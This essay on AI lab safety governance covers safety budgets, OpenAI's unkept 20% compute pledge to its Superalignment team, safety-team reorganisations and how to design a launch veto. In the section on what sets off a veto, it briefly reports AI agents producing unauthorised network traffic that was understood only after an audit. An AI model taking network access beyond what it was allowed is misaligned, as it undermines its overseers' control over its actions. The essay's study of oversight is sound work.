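A safety team can object only to problems it has found, and it needs people, money and computing power to find them. At a young lab, the chief executive usually allocates these resources and can weaken the team by giving it too little, without overruling it. A safety budget reserves some of these resources for safety work, which makes it harder to weaken the team quietly.

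### What a lab can reserve, and how the numbers mislead

Safety work needs money for outside testers, laboratory studies and salaries, and staff time to read the results properly. It also needs computing power, which labs usually count in hours of use of specialised chips called GPUs. Safety researchers need these chips to run a large model thousands of times and see how it misbehaves, or to train a small one to test a remedy. Computing power is often the hardest of the three resources to get, because product teams and researchers all want the same chips.

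Before a lab can set aside a safety budget, it has to decide what counts as safety work. Testing models for dangerous abilities clearly counts, and so does research on keeping them under human control. Other work is harder to classify because it also serves the business. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Security engineers protect the model from theft, but the lab would need them to protect customer data even if the model were harmless.

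Safe Superintelligence describes its whole business as building a safe AI system, so by its own definition it could report that 100% of its budget goes to safety. Sam Altman told the *New Yorker* in 2026 that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. Almost any research at an AI company could pass as safety-adjacent.

Each measure is also easy to inflate. Suppose the invented lab of sixty people spends $40 million a year, including $1.2 million on its safety team and $2.8 million on security, lawyers and moderating customers' content. Its safety share is 3% if it counts only the safety team and 10% if it counts all of these costs. Its four safety staff are 6.7% of the workforce. If it also counts six engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on filters, the share rises to 16.7%. If it counts only the time those engineers spend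 on filters, it has the equivalent of 4.6 full-time safety staff, or 7.7%.

Computing power can be a misleading measure of a safety budget, though it looks more objective because machines log it. A filter that checks every customer's request can use far more of it than safety research does. If the filter takes 6% of the lab's computing power and safety research takes 1%, the lab can truthfully report 7% while its safety researchers wait for chips. The lab can also assign them old hardware, or hours they can use only when nobody else wants them.

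### What outsiders know about the shares

No leading lab is known to regularly publish what share of its money, staff or computing power goes to safety. When CBS News asked several labs in April 2025 how much of their computing power they used for safety research, none gave a number.

A company that lists its shares must account for its spending, so Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the obvious place to look for the share it spends on safety. Its cover page links the company's legal form to a commitment to AI safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main points from the filing, and a safety share is not among them. Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic had played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. The filing runs to about 240,000 words, so it may still contain the figure. An investor should search its discussion of research and development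 costs, and ask the company if the figure isn't there.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company's disclosures describe effort rather than results. A safety share would also describe effort, but outsiders could compare it from year to year. Chakravorti wants a separate statement of the risks to the public, identifying who supervises the AI and showing whether they can actually overrule it.

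Outside estimates don't show how much labs spend on safety. Epoch AI has divided spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research and development, other computing, staff and everything else. It has no category for safety, and it could not separate out staff costs for Anthropic. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used a rough estimate of staffing to suggest that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred at most. That estimate depends heavily on which job titles are taken to mean safety work.

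Publications are easier to count. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, published in January 2026, covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, and the analysis tracked each lab's safety share over time. The method is cheap and anyone can repeat it, but it measures only what labs publish. A lab that shares its safety findings and keeps its best training methods secret will look more devoted to safety than it is. DeepMind's figures are also hard to compare with the others because they come from papers rather than a company blog, and the two serve different purposes.

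The most specific figures for a leading lab's computing for safety work come from OpenAI's Superalignment team and concern a promise the company apparently didn't keep.

### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, which is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do much of the work.

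OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised that, during those four years, work on controlling superintelligent AI would get "20% of the compute we've secured to date". OpenAI called its new team its main bet, but expected many teams to work on the problem. It treated the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT as additional work. The company therefore had a fairly clear idea of what would count towards the 20%, but the announcement included no timetable for providing the compute, no method of measuring it and no one to check that the promise was kept.

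About half a dozen people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the company never came close to providing the 20%. The team got its computing power from the company's ordinary computing budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Murati had made sure that GPT-4 Turbo went through a safety review, so an executive who insists on a review may still refuse computing power to safety researchers.

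The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Tech Brew, summarising the *New Yorker*'s later investigation, put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

The team depended on Sutskever's standing with the other founders to get computing power. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman returned. Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its computing power. Another source said the trouble had begun before then. If so, even a co-founder with a seat on the board could not get the team what OpenAI had promised.

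OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. On 17 May Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power. He added that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported that day that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into wider research. The company reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained.

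Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, so nobody outside the company has seen records of what the team received. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike had complained under his own name about the shortage of computing power. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and promised to keep raising the standard of safety work. In the passages Kahn quoted, they did not dispute his complaint about the shortage.

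### Why a pledge of today's computing power shrinks

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team might have received a small share of the company's computing power. Suppose a lab has secured 100 units of computing power, uses them all in the first year, and then triples its use every year. If it promises its safety team 20% of the original 100 units, spread evenly over four years, the team receives 5 units a year. That is 5% of the lab's use in the first year and about 0.2% in the fourth.

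| Year | Units the lab uses | Units for safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 5 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 | 0.2% |
| Total | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% |

In general, if a lab promises a fraction p of its first year's use over n years, and its use grows g times a year, the pledge comes to

p(g − 1) / (gⁿ − 1)

of everything it uses in that time. Tripling is a realistic assumption. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put the growth in spending on computing at about three times a year for OpenAI and four times for Anthropic. At four times a year, the same pledge would be worth 0.24%. Spending also understates the growth in computing power whenever chips become cheaper for the work they do.

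OpenAI's wording allowed other readings. If the lab instead gave safety 20 units every year, the total would be 80 units, or 2%. If it gave safety 20% of whatever it used each year, the total would be 800 units, forty times the amount in the table. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years with most of the promised amount in the fourth. The 1% to 2% that the team reportedly received would fit the last schedule, so OpenAI could have argued that it had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team.

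The four years run until July 2027. If OpenAI's computing use has grown as in the table, it could supply all 20 units in the fourth year alone by using less than 1% of that year's computing power on the problem. It may already have used that much on alignment research since 2024 simply because it grew, and a pledge that a lab can keep by accident doesn't protect its safety team.

### OpenAI's later reorganisations

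OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly since then. A former researcher cited in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) said that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across most work, had left by August 2024. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on whether it and the world were ready for AGI, resigned that October. OpenAI closed his AGI Readiness team and moved its members to other departments. Brundage wrote that no leading lab, including OpenAI, was ready, and that he left partly because of limits on what he could publish.

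In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, to other research. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post the following spring to work on healthcare. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had spread the preparedness work across several teams and put its Safety Advisory Group in charge of safety governance. A former employee told the newsletter that even insiders had found it hard to tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept those promises and who was responsible.

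In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team of six or seven people and moved them to similar work elsewhere. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reported that the company called this routine restructuring at a fast-growing company. The explanation is plausible in this case because much of the team's job was to explain OpenAI's goals to staff and the public. Closing the team would have lowered a count of safety staff by six or seven, but it probably did little to reduce safety research.

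The changes in the summer of 2026 were more important. In July OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice president, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*; Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams.

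OpenAI denied this on 18 August. A spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the team still existed, and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story. Both sides seem to agree that separate people now lead the work on each danger, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. OpenAI's answer at least identifies one executive responsible for them all.

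The dispute matters in practice because the head of preparedness is one of the executives who can propose changes to OpenAI's second safety framework. Dylan Scandinaro, who held that post for about five months, has moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. If nobody has replaced him, the reorganisation has also removed one of the people who can propose stricter rules.

OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra on 7 August, about a week after it had reportedly broken up the team responsible for spotting catastrophic risks, so the breakup doesn't show that the company stopped taking those risks seriously. The Next Web cautions that the order of the two events doesn't prove they are connected, and OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. Somebody in the new arrangement could still recognise a Critical model. But frequent changes are a problem because each new safety lead has to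 win chips, staff and the chief executive's trust again.

### One safety team, or safety staff in every team

Until 2024, Sutskever and Leike's researchers at OpenAI worked in an arrangement that Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, called "cloistered". Researchers who work apart from the engineers may learn about a new model late and propose remedies that don't suit it. The Next Web adds that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed but nobody acts on them. After Leike left, Altman and Brockman made a similar case, arguing for a tight feedback loop and close testing of the models that the company was actually building.

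Spreading safety staff across teams can also give them more real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the informed person often decides in practice, and a safety researcher who helps train an AI model knows more about it than one who receives it a week before launch.

However, this researcher then works for a product manager whose success depends on the launch. The manager sets the researcher's tasks, writes the performance review and can always find more urgent work. The safety work may shrink for months before anyone notices, without any single decision to cut it. When several product teams share responsibility for safety, nobody sees all the risks together. A model that is slightly worse at resisting misuse and slightly better at hiding its reasoning may pass two separate reviews, even though the combination should raise concern.

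A separate safety team also makes a budget much easier to protect. Its staff and chips have their own line in the accounts, and its leader can complain when the team has too few of either. When safety work is spread across the lab, most of it falls under other teams' budgets, where the lab can only estimate it.

A large lab can have safety researchers sit with the engineers while the head of safety decides their pay and promotion. It can also keep a smaller central group with its own computing power to write the overall assessment. A lab of sixty has too few people to do both. If it put one of its four safety staff in each product team, none of them would have a colleague to check their work or cover for them during a holiday. It should keep the four together and have them attend the engineers' planning meetings from the start of each project.

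### The proposal to spend a third of research budgets on safety

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors called for a much larger safety budget than any of these. They urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety, and argued that companies were spending enormous sums on making systems more capable while researchers still didn't know how to make them reliably safe.

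The proposed one-third share expresses a priority, that safety spending should be comparable with spending on capabilities. It does not come from a calculation of how much that share would reduce the danger. A critic can fairly ask why it shouldn't be a tenth or a half, but that is a weak reason to stay at 1%, because governments and companies routinely set budgets without knowing the ideal figure.

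Spending the money well would be harder. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If half of that went to research and development, a safety budget of one third of R&D would be about $1.6 billion for the quarter. Few people have supervised safety research on that scale, and a lab that had to spend the money at once would waste some of it. Raising the target over several years would solve much of this problem, as would running experiments that need many chips but few people, such as the automated research that Superalignment had planned.

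Under the broad definition, "ethical use" could cover a lab's lawyers, moderators and public policy staff, and a lab under pressure to reach a third would find it cheaper to reclassify existing work than to start new research. Some real safety research also makes models more useful, so a lab could meet the target with projects it wanted for commercial reasons. That is not always bad, because such work is more likely to keep its funding in a bad year. But outsiders would need to know how much of the third the lab would have spent anyway.

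Finally, a lab that was alone in diverting a third of its research budget might fall behind its competitors. The proposal avoids part of this problem because it calls for all large companies to act together, but it doesn't compel them to. European rules for the most powerful models require adequate resources for managing risk but set no percentage (see "What laws and outside auditors require").

Even if a young lab doesn't adopt the specific number, its safety spending should grow with its spending on capabilities, so that the chief executive can't increase one without the other.

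### A procedure for a lab of sixty

The invented lab should begin with a baseline. One person from finance and one from the safety team review the last two quarters and record what the lab spent on safety, using a written definition. A workable test is whether the lab would have done the work even if it had no effect on sales. They list filters, security and legal advice separately. Suppose they find the equivalent of 4.6 safety staff out of 60, $300,000 a year for outside testing, and 4% of the GPU-hours used for research in the latest quarter (20,000 of 500,000).

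The board then chooses a minimum safety budget. The safety team can estimate the computing needed for every test that the lab's own rules require before the next launch, and for the research it thinks most urgent. This estimate is a better guide than another company's percentage. In this case the team finds that it needs about 50,000 GPU-hours, so the board sets the minimum at 10% of research computing and gives the lab three quarters to reach it.

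The wording of the growth rule matters more than the starting figure. The floor should be a share of all the research computing the lab uses each quarter, including any it rents at short notice. With a 10% floor, if the lab's use triples to 1.5 million GPU-hours, the safety team's allowance rises from 50,000 to 150,000. A fixed reserve of 50,000 would fall to 3.3% of the total. The safety team should get the same generation of chips as everyone else and the same priority in the queue. For staff, the lab could reserve one in every ten new posts for safety. A lab with four safety staff would then have ten after growing from 60 to 120 people. Outside testing is easiest to fund with a fixed sum for each major release.

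The safety lead should decide how to use the budget without asking permission for each project, and should have an extra allowance, perhaps 2% of research computing, for the weeks before a launch. This allowance replaces the flex requests that OpenAI's executives could refuse. The chief executive may add to the budget at any time. In an emergency, the chief executive may borrow up to a fifth of the safety team's chips for two weeks, once a quarter, but must make up the lost computing time before the next go/no-go decision. Borrowing more should require a board vote, with the independent director in favour and the safety lead present to explain what the team would have to drop.

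If a founder controls the board, a board vote on cutting the safety budget creates a record but doesn't stop the cut. An investor can then use the funding agreement to require its consent for any budget below the minimum. The investor may prefer faster growth too, so the agreement should require the lab to tell every director when anyone asks for that consent. To stop a launch, the safety team needs a veto as well as a budget (see "Writing a safety veto that works").

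Every quarter the board should receive one page comparing the budget with what the team actually got. Someone in finance should prepare it from payroll and the computers' logs, and the safety lead should be able to add comments that the chief executive can't edit. In the fourth quarter after the lab adopted its floor, when it still has sixty people, the page might look like this.

| Resource | Agreed | Delivered |
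|---|---|---|
| Safety staff, full-time equivalent | 5 | 4.5 |
| Share of research computing | 10% | 6% |
| Outside testing for the quarter's release | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Extra allowance before launch | 2% of research computing | None |
| Average wait for chips | Same as other teams | 9 days, against 2 for others |

A director who looked only at money and staff would think the plan was nearly on track. The other lines show that the team probably missed some tests before the release. The director should ask which tests, and whether the lab launched without them.

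Budgets can also erode in ways that the page doesn't show at first. A safety post stays vacant while the lab fills product jobs in a month. The safety lead starts reporting to the head of product instead of the chief executive. Engineers borrow a tester for one launch and keep them for the next. The safety share rises in a quarter when the team hired nobody, because someone widened the definition of safety spending. Departures are another warning sign, especially if several people leave soon after the chief executive has refused what they asked for. Any of these can have an innocent explanation, but if two appear in the same quarter, the independent director should talk to the safety lead privately and ask what the team has stopped doing.

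## Writing a safety veto that works

Even if a safety team with plenty of staff and chips finds a serious problem a week before launch, the chief executive can still launch on time. A veto removes that option, but only if the founders and the safety lead agree on its details before anyone wants to use it. Founders will agree more readily if they can see the drawbacks and benefits of delaying a launch.

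### What a hold is worth

Suppose a two-week hold on a new model costs a lab $4 million in lost sales and idle staff. The harm at stake is $1 billion, most of which would fall on people outside the company. Holding pays if it cuts the chance of that harm by more than 4 million divided by 1 billion, or 0.4 percentage points. In general, a hold is worthwhile when

Δp × H > C,

where Δp is the cut in the probability of harm, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the hold.

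The company's own calculation is different because it can't lose more than it owns, however much damage its model does. Suppose everything it owns, including its insurance, is worth $200 million. A hold that cuts the chance of harm by 1 point would prevent $10 million of expected harm for $4 million, but would save the company only $2 million. A chief executive who judged the risk perfectly and served the shareholders faithfully would launch, because the company breaks even only at a cut of 2 points. Leaders in this position will therefore hold too rarely even if they are neither reckless nor badly informed. The problem is worse at a company with less to lose. With $50 million at stake and the same cost of delay, it breaks even only at a cut of 8 points.

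A hold reduces the risk only if somebody uses the time. The reduction is roughly the chance that the model has a flaw that would cause the harm, times the chance that two more weeks of work would find it, times the chance that the fix would succeed. If those chances are 2%, 50% and 80%, the hold cuts the risk by 0.8 percentage points, which justifies it for the public but not for the company. If the safety team has no tests left to run and no safeguard to build, the hold costs $4 million without reducing the risk.

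Nobody knows these probabilities well. A safety lead who puts the harm at $100 billion can justify a hold that cuts the risk by 0.004 percentage points, and a chief executive who calls the risk one in a million can justify almost any launch. The cost should also include what users lose by waiting, since a model that finds software flaws helps defenders too. If they lose another $3 million, the break-even rises to 0.7 percentage points. The calculation is more useful for setting the rules before a launch, and for showing afterwards what each side believed, than for settling an argument about a particular launch, which it will rarely do.

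### Which decisions the veto covers

A veto over releases alone is the easiest kind to define and for a founder to accept. A release is also when most kinds of misuse become possible, because most of a model's users are outside the lab. But by then the lab has spent the money and promised a release date. The veto also wouldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing.

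At the other extreme, the lab could require the safety lead to approve every training run and every internal use. Engineers at a lab of sixty people start experiments every day, so the safety lead would soon be signing requests without reading them.

A veto works better when it covers a short list of large steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest three: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment). A small lab should define release as any access by anyone outside the company, including previews, trials and tests by business partners. It should also apply the training veto mainly to the start of a run, because although engineers can save a half-trained model and resume later, the lab usually keeps paying for the chips it reserved.

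### What sets it off

A lab can tie the veto to a fixed test result, such as the invented lab's limit of five break-ins out of twenty. The safety lead then doesn't have to win an argument in launch week, because the founders agreed to the limit when nothing was at stake. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast.

Fixed limits can fail through chance and selective reporting. A model that can break into 40% of such systems will still break into five or fewer in a test of twenty about one time in eight. If the product team may repeat the test and report the better result, the chance of passing rises to almost one in four. The lab should therefore decide in advance how many runs it will do and count them all. Twenty systems is also a small sample, so testing more systems would help more than refining the limit.

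Tests also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from their agents in May 2026 but understood what it meant only after an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. A safety lead who is allowed to act on judgment can order a hold while the lab investigates. But this veto depends on the lead having the courage to use it, and a chief executive can always dismiss a hunch as unfounded.

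The two triggers can work together. Crossing a limit or missing a required test should automatically cause a hold. For anything else, the safety lead should be able to call a hold by writing down the concern and the work that would resolve it.

### Who holds it

One person holding the veto can act quickly and is accountable for the decision, but can also be ill, mistaken or easy to pressure. A committee knows more and is harder to intimidate, but its members can avoid individual responsibility, and whoever appoints the chair may control the result. An outsider is the most independent but usually knows the least about the model. For a small lab, the best compromise is probably to give the veto to the safety lead, with a named deputy and a director to whom both can appeal.

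The founders shouldn't hold the veto, and the chief executive shouldn't choose the holder alone. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes that the board ratify appointments to a lab's safety bodies. Caputo points out that a board can't counterbalance a chief executive if its information comes from groups the chief executive controls. Protecting the veto holder from dismissal matters as much as how they are appointed (see "Protecting the people who say no").

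Banks offer the best statistical evidence on whether a risk officer's standing matters. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank groups that held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each bank's risk controls every year on six items. Four covered the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two covered the experience and activity of the board's risk committee.

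They then measured tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, which averaged 4.7% between 1995 and 2010. A bank whose controls scored one standard deviation higher had tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower the following year, depending on the statistical model. That is a useful but modest improvement, equivalent to an average fall of about 4.1% to 4.4% on the worst days instead of 4.7%.

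Cautious banks may choose both strong controls and safer business. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time and ran further tests, which suggested that changes in risk appetite could not explain the whole result, but they said the effects of controls and risk appetite were very hard to separate. They also found that longer-serving chief executives tended to have weaker risk functions, which is relevant to anyone joining a lab that its founder has always run. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, so having one no longer distinguished banks with strong risk functions from those with weak ones.

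The reporting line may matter more. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Among 85 large American banks, those whose risk officer reported to the board returned 24 to 33 percentage points more than otherwise similar banks, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive returned 28 to 37 points less. Giving the risk officer a seat among the top executives made no clear difference.

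These very large effects come from only 13 banks, seven with a risk officer who reported to the board and six with one who reported to the chief executive. A few unusual banks could have produced them, and Aebi and colleagues could not rule out hidden differences between the groups. They also warned that the safer arrangement might weaken a bank's results in normal years.

Both studies measured losses to the banks' own shareholders rather than harm to the public, and neither examined a veto. The banks were also large, old and closely supervised. A start-up can reasonably copy the reporting line, because it costs almost nothing and the conflict of interest is much the same, but it shouldn't expect gains of that size.

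### Whether silence means hold or go

Under some rules, a launch goes ahead unless the safety lead objects by a deadline. This prevents a slow or stubborn reviewer from blocking a product by never finishing the review, which OpenAI also wanted to prevent when it gave its safety group only an advisory role. But the product team can then avoid an objection by sending the results just before the deadline, and a launch can go ahead because the safety lead is ill.

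European medicine makers work under the opposite rule. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires every licensed manufacturer to have at least one "qualified person" permanently available. Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), no batch can go on sale until the qualified person has certified that the company made and tested it according to the law and the medicine's licence. Until then, the batch stays at the factory or travels under quarantine to another approved site. The company also needs safeguards, such as separate storage, to keep uncertified stock from being sold.

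The qualified person must know the production steps in detail and enter each certification in a register, which inspectors can examine for at least five years. A batch can still be certified after an unexpected departure from the approved process if the medicine meets its registered specifications and someone investigates and concludes that the effect is negligible. The *QP Code of Practice 2025* (2025), which applies in Britain, adds a professional duty to refuse batches of a kind the person doesn't know well enough.

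A lab can copy the default and the lock. Its software for switching on customer access can require the safety lead's digital approval, much as programmers already require a second person to approve changes to code. But the safety lead can't be as certain as the qualified person who releases a batch of medicine. A regulator has already approved the medicine, so the qualified person's main task is to confirm that the batch matches the approved recipe. A new AI model has no approved recipe, so the safety lead has to judge whether the model itself is safe enough.

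Even in medicine, the qualified person who certifies a batch can give in to pressure. The European QP Association asked its members whether they would certify a batch if inspectors had issued a notice of non-compliance against a site that helped to make it. Fewer than a quarter of the members replied, but 44% of the 413 who did said they would certify it to avoid a shortage. That may be the right choice for patients who need the drug. The directive also allows a licence holder with the right qualifications to act as the qualified person. Labs should not copy this rule, because it would let a founder with a doctorate in machine learning approve the founder's own launch.

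The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows what can happen when silence or doubt counts as approval. Foam struck its wing during launch in January 2003, and engineers asked for pictures of the damage. Managers did not pursue the request, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators found that engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe.

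If a model stays off until the safety lead answers, the safety lead needs a deadline. Ten working days from receiving the final model and all the results is reasonable for a small lab. If the deadline passes without an answer, the independent director should decide, and the model should stay off in the meantime.

### How long a hold lasts

A hold of fixed length limits the delay, and a founder can plan around it. But a chief executive who disagrees can wait out a two-week hold and then launch the same model. A hold that lasts until the lab meets a condition forces it to fix the problem, unless the condition is so vague that nobody can tell when the lab has met it. A hold could last for ever if the lab has to show that the model is safe, but it can end if the lab only has to show that outside testers can't get round the filter in 200 attempts.

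The break-even sum can help here if the lab applies it week by week. Suppose each week of delay costs $2 million. The first week of testing cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm by 0.6 percentage points, which is worth $6 million, and the second cuts it by another 0.1 points, worth $1 million. The lab should hold for one week and then launch, even though the two weeks together would still be worth more than they cost.

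A safety lead could therefore have the right to call a hold alone for up to two weeks, with a stated condition that ends it sooner. Extending the hold should require someone else's agreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar split for outside supervisors, who could order a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, with a fast appeal for the lab. Two weeks won't always be enough. OpenAI took 27 days to release GPT-6 Astra after announcing its concerns, and it had far more people to work on the problem than a young lab would.

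### Who can lift it, and what an override costs

If only the safety lead can lift a hold, nobody else can correct a bad one, and a frustrated founder's easiest remedy is to replace the safety lead. If the chief executive can lift it alone, the safety lead can only advise and delay. The board is the natural place for an appeal if the founder doesn't control it. If the founder does, lifting a hold should require the independent director's vote, and the founders should put that rule in the charter or an investment agreement that they can't change alone.

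An override should also demand something of the people who order it. The least demanding requirement is to give written reasons. This makes a chief executive answer the actual objection, though after a few launches the reasons can become boilerplate that nobody reads. Notifying the directors lets them intervene, but only if they are told before the launch.

Publishing an override hurts a leader the most, and it has the worst side effects. It can show attackers where a model is weak. It also gives the chief executive a reason to press the safety lead to withdraw an objection, so that there is no override to publish. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish that the decision was made and who overrode the warning, but keep the evidence and the objectors' names confidential. That deals with the first problem but not the second. To deal with the second, a lab needs a list of objections that includes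 the withdrawn ones.

NASA tried a version of this after the Columbia disaster. The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would own the safety requirements and approve every waiver of them. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. NASA set one up under its chief engineer. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both said "no go" to the next shuttle flight, because foam might still come loose from some fittings on the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and publicly explained why. The two officials recorded their dissent but didn't appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle flew in July and returned safely.

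The shuttle's safe return is weak evidence that Griffin was right, because a flight with a one in a hundred chance of disaster nearly always ends well. The way he overruled the objectors is more instructive, because everyone knew who had objected, who had accepted the risk and why the crew would have a way out. A lab can copy this openness and the rule that the people responsible for a deadline can't waive a safety requirement, but it doesn't have the thousands of engineers who let NASA run a separate chain of technical authority. A founder's override also deserves more suspicion than Griffin's did, because founders usually own shares in their labs and Griffin had no such stake in the shuttle.

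### Four requirements for a credible veto

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a quick way to check whether a veto is real. A lab has to supply the name of the person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number somebody else can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has used or tested the stop, the lab should say so.

The requirements would expose many weak vetoes. A lab that can answer only "our leadership team takes safety seriously" meets none of them. The last requirement is the hardest for the leading labs to meet, where no safety team is known to have forced a stop.

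A lab with a weak veto could still pass by naming the founder's oldest friend, giving yesterday's date, reporting zero holds and staging a drill on a trivial feature. The number of holds is the easiest answer to misread, because many could mean a vigilant safety lead or careless engineers, and none could mean good models or a frightened safety lead. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge. That is a better measure, although a lab can inflate it by logging small corrections. They treat their examples from other industries as illustrations, not proof, and three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. Their requirements are best used to reject bad arrangements quickly. A director who gets four good answers should still ask who can dismiss the named person.

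The drill is worth doing at a lab of any size. Twice a year, the independent director picks a scheduled release without warning the engineers, and the safety lead calls a hold on it. An observer times how long the engineers take to close access and checks whether anyone can still reach the model. The drill can reveal gaps that a policy document would not, such as one customer's preview still running after the engineers have closed the main service in 40 minutes.

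### Over-caution, blame and talent

Opponents of vetoes say that safety leads will use them too often. Safety leads do have a career incentive to hold launches, because they get blamed when a launch goes wrong and little credit when it goes well. But a lab should tolerate many false alarms if a hold costs far less than the harm it could prevent. If each hold costs $4 million and a justified one prevents an otherwise certain $1 billion harm, holds break even when one in 250 is justified.

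A small lab can take little comfort from that ratio, because it has to pay for the other 249. Six such holds in a year would cost the invented lab $24 million, equal to 60% of the $40 million it spends annually. This cost is the best argument for time limits, early access to the model and an outside person who must agree to extensions. Somewhat reassuringly, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk controls also earned more on their assets over the whole period. Failing to use a veto deserves as much attention as overusing it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. A lab should review the launches its safety lead approved as well as the ones it held.

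A veto can also shift blame to the safety lead. Once they have signed, the chief executive can point to the signature, and engineers may stop looking for problems they think are someone else's job. In medicine, the qualified person answers for each batch, but the company that holds the marketing licence keeps ultimate responsibility for the drug's safety throughout its life. A lab's rules should likewise state that the safety lead's approval doesn't relieve the chief executive of responsibility.

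The safety lead needs fair treatment too. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. A safety lead who expects punishment for every bad outcome will likewise refuse difficult launches. Reviewers should judge whether the safety lead looked at the evidence and answered the warnings, not just how the launch turned out.

The third objection is that good engineers will leave for a lab that ships faster. Some probably will, and at a lab of sixty people, losing three of the best could hurt more than a delayed launch. Nobody seems to have measured how often a veto causes this. Labs can also lose people by neglecting safety, as OpenAI did in 2024. A review that engineers can plan for will probably bother them much less than a surprise just before a launch.

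A rival may still gain from the delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a binding stop puts the first lab to adopt it at a disadvantage, so they propose that such stops take effect only after an agreed number of labs have signed up. That may take years. In the meantime, a start-up can begin with a veto over its own most dangerous launches, where a mistake could end the company anyway.

### A model clause for a lab of sixty

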